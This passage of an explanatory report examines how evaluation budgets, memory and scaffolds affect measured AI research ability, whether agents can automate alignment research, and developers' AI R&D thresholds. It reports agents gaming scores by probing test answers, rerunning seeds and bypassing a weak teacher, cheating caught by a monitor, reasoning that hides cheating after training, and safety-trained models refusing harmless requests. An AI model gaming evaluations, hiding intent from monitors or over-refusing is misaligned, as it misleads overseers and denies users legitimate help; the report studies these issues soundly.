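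More reasoning at each step may help more than extra days. In trial runs of the shadow evaluations without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and finished within a few days. With reasoning set to extra-high, its papers improved, though not enough. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that even several more weeks would not have led the agents to a better approach. They didn't test this, but it is plausible for these models because the agents didn't use their full budgets.

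### Would better memory help?

Misattributed numbers are the failure that better memory could most directly reduce. If an agent stored each result with a link to the run that produced it, and the scaffold rejected any number without one, it would be much harder for the agent to accidentally report an accuracy from the wrong experiment. The agent could still repeat a run until it got a lucky score, unless the record also showed every repeat and the write-up had to disclose them.

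Agents also lost track of their instructions. In the shadow evaluations, both agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them, and both final papers were too long. Kirgis and colleagues blame compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary that can omit instructions. Keeping the original instructions word for word should help agents stay within page limits, but it didn't lead to good research in the Codex rerun, where the agent reread its instructions on every turn and still ran experiments too small to support a conclusion.

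In the two main runs, a bug in the scaffold kept crashing the sessions, forcing the agent to restart from its project files and a short summary. This happened 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, but the two papers had similar faults. There is no sign that lost context was the main cause of those faults, though two runs on different questions can't rule out an effect.

Agents that backtrack poorly might even do better with less memory. They could have given the problem to a subagent with a clean context that contained none of the failed approaches. They routinely used subagents for other work but rarely to start again. A scaffold could force such a restart whenever reviews stop improving. Nobody in these evaluations tried forcing one, so we don't know whether the agents would have found a better approach or the same one.

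More memory or time would not help the agents recognize that a hand-picked dataset is too weak to support a general conclusion. AI reviewers often raised this criticism, but the agents gave it about the same weight as minor complaints and responded by adding caveats. Newer models may do better here. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 met 67% of the research items and Opus 5.5 met 80%, with the same scaffold and rules.

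Models have also become better at learning from their own notes. Kirgis and colleagues cite an earlier Epoch AI test in which leading models, including Opus 4.8, failed to improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even though they could write down lessons. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games. None of these three models was tested in InnovationEval, the shadow evaluations or *Into the Unknown*, so those studies may understate what agents can now do with memory. However, a board game gives a clear score after every attempt, which a research project usually doesn't.

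The newest models still fall short on ordinary research work. Epoch AI grades models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and holds them to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) later tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard for an employee.

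## How could a test miss an ability that appears only after long work?

A failed test is evidence that a system lacks an ability only if the system had enough time, enough attempts and suitable software. The agents in the shadow evaluations and *Into the Unknown* mostly stopped on their own, so time limits don't explain most of their failures. Many standard tests cut the agent off much earlier.

### One score or a budget curve?

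Most evaluators choose a limit on time, tokens or money and report the score at that limit. A budget curve plots the score s(x) against the limit x. In a note on ways to measure agents, METR (2026) points out that one score is enough if the curve flattens early, because any reasonable limit then gives much the same result. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound.

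Suppose that with 100,000 tokens, model A scores 30% and model B scores 26%, but each tenfold increase in tokens adds 4 points to A's score and 12 to B's. With 10 million tokens, B leads by 50% to 38%, so anyone who used the 100,000-token test to pick a model for a long project would wrongly choose A.

RE-Bench, which METR introduced in 2024, showed early on how much the time limit matters. According to Transformer, it has seven AI research tasks that take people at least eight hours. Agents outperformed human experts when both had little time, but the experts moved ahead when both had much more. A short test alone would have overstated the agents' ability relative to the experts'. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples: an agent quickly takes the improvements within its reach and then finds little else, while people can go on to harder ones.

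In another July note, METR (2026) measured the budget at which the two curves cross, which it calls the expenditure horizon. Beyond it, people achieve more than agents for the same money. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour to cut the training time by 1%. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' horizons were between zero and about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The human figure is rough because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI judge's estimates.

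### Scores that rise with larger budgets

In computer security, tests with small token budgets can miss much of what recent models can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in March 2026 that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. With these larger budgets, the models solved some tasks that no model had solved before.

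AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in later tests, agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of its smaller security tasks. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the leading models' 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14.

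A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week of work takes billions. The limit can therefore affect forecasts as well as scores. AISI had estimated that horizons on its security tasks were doubling every 4.7 months under a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month figure holds for those models too, their horizons double every 2.9 months at the higher limit.

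In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limits on five benchmarks in other fields. They tested six models, the newest being Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
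| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because the usual limits were already high. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is unreliable because it amounts to about one and a half problems on a 12-problem test.

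The scoring method also makes these curves look better than they would in practice. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Such a curve can never fall, and some of the rise comes from extra guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. Even the lower figure probably overstates the gain to expect in open-ended research, where nobody can pick out the one right answer from a long list.

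A curve can also flatten because of the test software. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave three similar answers in a row. In runs without feedback, this rule ended more than 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench. The rule saves money, but it stops the model when the model seems stuck, which is when a person might take a break. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a fresh start or a new idea would have helped.

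In the same study, McFadyen and colleagues calculated what would happen if they divided the tokens for one long run among ten independent runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance of at least one correct answer rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better there with one long run. This suggests that the newer models do worse on hard mathematics when they have to start again, though 12 problems are too few to be sure.

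*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that the gains from larger budgets varied between tasks and shrank as problems became more complex. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period it studied, but that later models could use larger budgets before this happened. A limit that was generous for one generation may therefore be too low for the next. For this reason, the AI researcher Noam Brown proposed in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that evaluators report budget curves.

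### Do models differ in how well they use extra tokens?

Some measures, such as log-perplexity, give the model no room to deliberate. Log-perplexity is lower when a model is better at predicting each next token of an existing text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Indexes that combine many benchmarks do not show this acceleration.

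In a note on December 5, 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the gap between the perplexity of OpenAI's models and their measured capabilities. The Swedish news site Techkoll summarises it in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The researchers think models also differ in how effectively they use extra output tokens. Developers can improve this skill, and with it benchmark scores, while log-perplexity hardly changes. The balance between this skill and the ability that log-perplexity measures has varied among OpenAI's models, and most benchmarks don't limit output length, so benchmark scores and log-perplexity can diverge.

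If this is right, two models that do equally well on short answers could differ greatly after a week of work. It is still a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whom Techkoll also cites, wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capabilities with almost no change in loss, the same kind of measure as log-perplexity. That fits the hypothesis, as does AISI's finding that newer models gain more from larger budgets, although newer models are better in other ways too. A more direct test would compare the budget curves of models with matching short-answer scores.

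### What can thirty failures rule out?

A generous budget is not enough if success is rare. As with repeated attempts at one problem, n independent runs that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate still compatible with n failures is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So −np ≈ −3, and the highest rate is about 3/n. The approximation is poor for very few runs, so the table uses the exact formula.

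| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of almost 10%. By the same measure, GPT-6 Astra's 15 failures in *Into the Unknown* are compatible with success on nearly one in five similar problems, and the two rejected papers in the main shadow evaluations rule out very little.

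Evaluators sometimes exclude rare successes on purpose. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task only if it succeeded in at least two of five runs, so that one lucky run would not count. A model with a 10% chance of success per run would pass that test only about 8% of the time. The rule makes sense for measuring what a model can do dependably, but in research a single success can matter a great deal, especially to a developer who can pay for thousands of runs and has a good verifier.

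The calculation also applies only to the budget tested. If a model fails in three hundred one-hour runs, we still know little about how often it would succeed in week-long runs.

### Cost, scaffolds and leaked answers

Long runs are expensive to repeat. Each run in the shadow evaluations had a budget of $3,000, so 300 such runs would cost $900,000. Experiments can cost more than the model itself, and they made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs. Comparing AI with people adds to the cost. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) calculates that METR would have to pay at least $8,000 for one person to attempt one 160-hour task. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs.

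AISI is trying to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs. This could work well where scores rise smoothly. It would be least reliable for an ability that appears suddenly after long work, because the lower-budget runs would show no sign of it.

A weak scaffold can hide an ability even with a large budget. An April 2026 post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, criticized METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that many programmers use. A reader pointed out that METR had done so and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. Another commenter was surprised, because scores on Terminal-Bench vary a lot between scaffolds. The choice of scaffold probably matters more for projects that last for days, where the scaffold determines what an agent remembers from earlier sessions.

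Leaked answers make a test overstate ability instead of missing it. Transformer reports that METR acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of its original task set, have public solutions. A leak can also look like an ability that appears late, because an agent with more time has more chances to find or recall the answer. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the official software fix much more often at higher effort. Scores that rise with a larger budget therefore don't prove better reasoning.

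### A proposed test of machine incubation

None of these evaluations can separate incubation from extra computation. The following proposal adapts the human break experiment to do so, and it uses the fact that an evaluator can copy an AI agent:

1. An agent works on a problem until it has spent half of its budget. If it solves the problem, the evaluator leaves that problem out.
2. The evaluator saves the agent's context and files and makes eight copies, so that each copy starts from the same failed attempt.
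3. Each copy spends the other half of the budget on the problem. It also does a routine side job of fixed length, such as reformatting a spreadsheet, so total compute is the same for all eight.

The copies cover every combination of three choices. The first is whether a copy resumes the problem at once and does the side job last (continuous work) or does the side job first (interrupted work). The second is whether it keeps its record of the failed attempt or resumes the problem in a clean context. The third is whether it reads documents from unrelated fields or routine text of the same length. An interrupted copy reads this material during the side job, and a continuous copy reads it when it resumes the problem. The material stays in the context even when the evaluator erases everything else.

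| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| More computation is all that matters | All eight versions do about equally well, and all improve with a larger budget |
| Forgetting a wrong approach | Copies with erased memory do better, whether or not the side job comes first |
| Noticing a chance cue | Copies that read the unrelated documents do better |
| The interruption itself | Interrupted copies do better even with their memory intact and only routine text to read |

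In the test of chance cues, if the documents help only the continuous copies, the agent can use a hint while it is working on a problem but can't connect one to a problem it has set aside, which people in Mednick's experiment could do. Random documents will rarely contain anything useful, so some sets should include a disguised hint. An agent that misses these hints has trouble noticing connections. One that uses them but gains nothing from random documents may need better material.

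Two of the eight versions provide a check on the experiment. With memory erased and only routine text, the continuous and interrupted copies receive the same input when they return to the problem. If the model's weights are fixed, both copies should do equally well. A clear difference would suggest that something, such as a file of notes, had survived the erasure.

To test consolidation, two more copies spend part of their remaining problem budget rewriting their notes. One does so during the break, and the other does so immediately and keeps working without a break. If both do better than the copies that kept raw records, consolidation helps. If these two do equally well, the break adds nothing to consolidation.

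The problems should be newer than the model's training data, and the agents should have a frozen snapshot of the literature instead of the live web. Where a computer can't check the answers, experts should judge them without knowing which copy of the model produced each one. Including some good answers written by people would show whether the judges can recognise success. Evaluators also need to check the logs to count every background call and confirm that no copy worked on the problem during its side job.

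Evaluators should tell agents their total budget because, as METR notes, someone with a week would plan differently from someone with a day. But they shouldn't tell agents whether an interruption is coming. To draw a budget curve, evaluators should repeat the experiment at several budgets, since an agent halfway through a week-long run will have worked differently from one that expected to stop at that point.

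The main obstacle is the size of the test. An evaluator needs about 200 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% between two versions. Testing all eight versions would therefore take 1,600 second halves, which would cost $2.4 million at $1,500 each or $32,000 at $20 each. But the $20 runs could test only what happens over short periods, as most experiments on people do. Finding 200 new problems of the right difficulty might be harder than paying for the runs. The evaluator could use fewer problems and run each one several times, but the results would then depend more on which problems were chosen.

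## Could such systems do alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI hopes that the automated AI researcher it plans to have by March 2028 will do some of this work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that chief executive Sam Altman set that deadline in October 2025, along with a September 2026 deadline for an AI research intern, which the company says it met. OpenAI also says it can't assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

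OpenAI's claim is plausible for skills that both jobs need, such as programming and running experiments. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still decided which results to pursue. Those decisions are especially hard in alignment research because researchers have no agreed test for many results.

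### How people check alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of work | Example in alignment | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Training a model to agree less often with users' false beliefs | A score on a test |
| "Normal science" | Finding out why training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere | Further experiments, predictions and mathematics |
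| Conceptual research | Judging whether a set of tests shows that a more capable model is safe | Thinking and arguing about it |

Designing the test is often the hardest part of an experiment. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups this task with conceptual research, because an agent that can run experiments may still be unable to decide what they should measure. Some questions also cannot be scored at all. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

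### An experiment with a weak teacher

The best-known experiments so far come from Anthropic and use clear scores. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

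PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, and s and c are the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher and from correct labels, respectively. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods and submit answers without limit. They also had more working time, since the two people would have worked only 112 hours at eight hours a day.

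The agents also gamed the score. Some trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Some worked out correct test answers by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. In a programming version of the task, they ran the code to see if it worked, which made the teacher unnecessary. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. The score of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, but the winning method also worked on mathematics and programming data not used in the main search.

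Another method succeeded on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for programming. A third method estimated when the teacher was likely to be wrong and corrected its labels. It scored 0.78 in the experiment, but with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production software it improved results by only half a point, which could be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's preferences badly. They don't report trying the 0.97 method at that scale.

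### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five tests. It combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on even a single one of the tests.

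The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. They also helped on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did well in nearly all comparisons on Petri, an automated audit in which a model generates situations that might provoke bad behaviour. Another version of the paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. This narrower title fits the evidence better because people already knew how to measure every failure in the study.

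For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. This exaggerates the agents' advantage, because they kept the best of about 150 attempts while the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

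The results depended heavily on the choice of tests. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single test of resistance to hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test but made results worse on one related test and barely better on another. In single-test runs on jailbreaks, many of the highest-scoring models also refused harmless requests, and one answered only 6% of them. People caught these models only because they had thought to include a separate check.

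The check on general ability was looser and could miss a drop of 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by about 10 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method.

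In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best data had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the same kind of audit guided the search and supplied the final score, so we know little about behaviour it didn't measure.

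### What would longer work add?

On scored tasks, more time helped for a while. Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for a week on each of two larger models. The best method came 15 hours before the end for one model and 80 hours before the end for the other, where the next 112 submissions brought no improvement. A higher score also didn't always mean a safer model. On deception, a middle-ranked method did about as well in the Petri audit as the top-ranked method.

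Every attempt began in a fresh session, so the agents relied on a file of earlier methods and scores to continue the project. Sharing results probably helped too. Agents working on sycophancy closed 23% of the gap with a common forum and 17% without one, though each figure comes from one run and repeated runs varied by more than this difference. Wen and colleagues found that sharing worked best when each agent had a local copy of everyone's findings. By browsing, agents could then find results they would not have known to search for, which provided a few of the chance cues that ordinary retrieval tends to miss.

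Background recombination might widen the search. In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents that were given different starting directions did better than agents that chose their own, because the latter soon converged on a few methods. But in Chen and colleagues' jailbreak runs, giving five agents five different human ideas brought no lasting benefit, because the agents converged again within about 20 attempts. In two other runs, requiring more novel methods gave equal or better scores. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

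When experiments need interpretation, extra reasoning would help most if agents used it to test rival explanations. With memory, they could connect an odd result with one from months earlier, and recombination could suggest why both occurred. The agents in the shadow evaluations did little of this, although they had time and money left.

Conceptual research has the most to gain from new combinations of ideas, but it has the weakest means of selecting the good ones. A longer run might find more objections to an argument, but no test would show which ones are sound, and METR found models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Errors in memory would also be hardest to notice here, because no experiment would expose them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still played a pivotal role when agents created benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. This is consistent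 with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose agents did well without human ideas on tests that people had already chosen.

### The case for automation

Carlsmith argues that if AI speeds up capability research while safety work still depends on a small number of people, they will probably not finish it before dangerous systems arrive. He therefore proposes the intermediate goal of building AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), because an aligned superintelligence could do that research too. So if people can solve the whole problem alone, they can also build the AI researcher first and use it to finish sooner. This approach might work even if people could not solve the whole problem alone.

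An AI doing alignment research would have to do conceptual work that people can't easily check. Carlsmith proposes automating experiments first and using them to improve the checking. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help, perhaps by listening to two copies debate. A method that leads them to the right answers would deserve some trust on questions without known answers. Researchers could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check, to estimate how it will do on problems they can't check.

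This is a good plan for finding methods that fail, but it can't fully establish that a method works on conceptual questions, because success in string theory may not carry over to judging whether an AI is safe. Even partial automation would help because, as frmsaul argues, handing scored tasks to AI would free people to study threats, design better measures and interpret surprising results.

### Convincing work that is wrong

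In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI make the main case against using such systems for alignment research. They imagine a programme in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe. They argue that even if every agent is honest, the programme could produce a confident assessment that is badly wrong.

Developers train agents partly on human approval, which teaches the agents to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. If a body of work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, then 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain, raising the subtle share from 20% to 69%. Training on the reviewers' verdicts would raise that share further. Agents may also make mistakes no person would make, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that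 it is being tested.

The best reply is that human reviewers are fallible too, and science has progressed anyway because later experiments expose earlier errors. Alignment experiments are often quick and cheap to repeat. Bowkis and colleagues accept that iteration corrects many errors, but point out that it works only when failures are safe. The next experiment will probably expose a false claim about a small model, but a false judgment that a very capable model is safe might come to light only after its release. The reply is therefore strong for scored and experimental work, but weak for the final decision about whether such a model is safe.

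Errors that many studies or reviewers share are a separate problem. Suppose ten studies find that a model is safe, and each has a probability e = 0.1 of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. Now add a probability c = 0.05 that all ten rest on the same false assumption. The chance that all n studies are wrong becomes

c + (1 − c)eⁿ

With n = 10, this is about 5%, and adding studies that share the assumption will not reduce it. Agents and reviewers built on the same model share blind spots, so c is probably higher for them.

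Human researchers also follow fashions, so this problem is not unique to AI. Developers can reduce it by combining different kinds of evidence and using models from several companies. The regrading of *Into the Unknown* showed that such models don't all judge alike, but another model's judgment is useful only if it is accurate. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes HackBench, which tests whether agents can locate the tricks that raise a score without doing the intended work. Current agents did not locate them well enough.

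### A hundred results and five reviews

Suppose agents produce 100 results a week and experts can check five. After a year, 4,940 results would be unchecked, and the same experts would need 19 years to check them.

If ten of each week's results are wrong, a random sample of five has a 58% chance of containing none of them. Even when the experts find an error, about nine others remain in the unchecked work. Sampling can show roughly how reliable the agents are, but only slowly. If the experts check 20 results over four weeks and all are sound, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

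An AI reviewer could read everything. The table assumes that it wrongly rejects 10% of the 90 sound results.

| Wrong results that the AI reviewer catches | Results it passes | Wrong results among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 of 10 (shares the agents' blind spots) | 89 | 8 | 9% |
| 8 of 10 | 83 | 2 | 2.4% |

A good reviewer removes most of the errors, while one that shares the agents' blind spots is almost useless. The two would look similar to someone who only counts how many results pass. Experts could tell them apart by planting known errors among the results and seeing how many the reviewer finds.

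Reliable scores shrink the problem much more. Checking all 1,601 of Chen and colleagues' methods at five a week would take more than six years. But the scores identified one winner for each of ten failures, and experts could check those ten methods in two weeks. They would also have to check the tests, which is a better use of their time because one flaw in them affects every result. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas was much faster than proposing them would have been, though they expect the ideas to be harder to verify if agents optimize only for the score.

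For work without a reliable score, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much of the original research the studies had preserved. If five studies could stand in for 100 results, experts could read them all, but they would still miss any error shared by the whole body of research.

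### What a record of days of reasoning can verify

A complete record lets a reviewer check which experiments an agent ran, in what order, and whether the reported numbers came from them. Chen and colleagues also locked each short paper before the agent saw any result, so nobody could later change the stated aim to fit the outcome.

The record of failures is just as useful, because it lets a reviewer see whether a winning score was the first attempt or the best of 150. The reviewer can then allow for luck or ask for a fresh test.

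Reading the whole record is rarely practical. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents averaged 41 tokens per second. At that rate, one agent would write about 10.6 million tokens in three days, or roughly eight million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 13 working weeks to read them. Chen and colleagues' monitor also had to process each record in pieces, which makes it easy to miss errors that depend on two distant steps.

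The written reasoning may not reveal why the agent reached a decision, either. Attempts at cheating still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning, which is partly why Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of them. The company warns that this might not hold for future models. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning hid its cheating but didn't stop it.

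Even a complete and truthful record can't show that the agent measured the right thing. It might contain every step of an experiment on honesty and give no sign that the test measures politeness instead. It also omits explanations the agent never considered. A reviewer has to think about the question independently to find those, and a longer record doesn't make that quicker.

### Will capability research speed up first?

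Agents may also transform capability research well before they can do most alignment research. Capability researchers have many clear scores and can try again after a failed training run. Chen and colleagues add that their experiments took half an hour each, while some alignment failures may appear only during days of agent work. Frmsaul says AI companies are focusing on automating capability tasks.

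Carlsmith gives two reasons for hope. Companies want AI to do biology and other sciences with imperfect feedback, so they have a commercial reason to solve many of the checking problems that alignment research faces. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capability experiments. Neither reason guarantees that the solutions will come in time, and he thinks restraint on capabilities remains extremely important.

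A developer could use each new model for safety research first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announces an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Häggström (2026) calls this period far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI accelerating safety research.

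Capability research could also continue on older models in the meantime. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing time that one set of training experiments spent on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed time. If agents spent the 14 days on alignment at the rate in the example above, they would produce 200 results, and the experts could check ten of them.

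## Which risk thresholds apply, and have they been reached?

A developer that plans to slow down when its agents start to speed up AI research has to notice the speedup in time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published AI R&D thresholds for this purpose, which are levels of AI contribution to AI research at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met one of its thresholds. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. METR had published its own estimate of Anthropic's progress five days earlier, and outsiders disagree about what that estimate means.

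### What the three companies measure

Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic lists version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, as the current one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what that version requires. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

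| Company | Threshold | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | The same plans as for the threshold below |
| Anthropic | AI capabilities improve at twice the baseline pace, or the company expects them to, and AI is plausibly a substantial part of the reason | Records of critical development work, ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review |
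| OpenAI ("High") | A model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | AI research is fully automated. Signs of this are an agent better than human research scientists, or new model generations in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard |
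| Google DeepMind (acceleration) | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind (automation) | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | A higher level of security, and a reviewed safety case |

Some of these thresholds are much higher than others. Doubling the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's acceleration threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI treats as a sign of the Critical level. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". OpenAI specifies no success rate for its High level, so it's unclear how the "automated research intern" it announced in September compares with a very good mid-career engineer.

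None of the six thresholds sets a level for test-time compute, memory or the length of autonomous work. The companies treat these mainly as details of testing. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI aims to test models with the best available scaffolds. It lists long-range autonomy as a research subject but sets no threshold for it that would trigger safeguards. Google DeepMind tries to test models with scaffolds like those people are likely to build. Anthropic's October 2024 policy did set a checkpoint based on the length of work, at software tasks of two to eight hours. Public models have since passed that checkpoint on METR's tasks.

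An advantage of a threshold based on the pace of progress is that it would cover a speed-up from any source, including slow research. If agents found better training methods by working for weeks or by recombining old notes, the next models would improve faster even if no one had tested the agents for this ability. But the developer would see the improvement only after the research had succeeded.

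Anthropic's acceleration threshold also covers substantial acceleration before full automation. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had objected that the report's argument overlooked this possibility. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". It still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but largely because of evidence from outside the report.

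Three new versions of Anthropic's policy took effect in the ten weeks to July 8, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on an updated threshold for automated AI research. Frequent revision is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it makes a company's statements about a "threshold" hard to compare across reports.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

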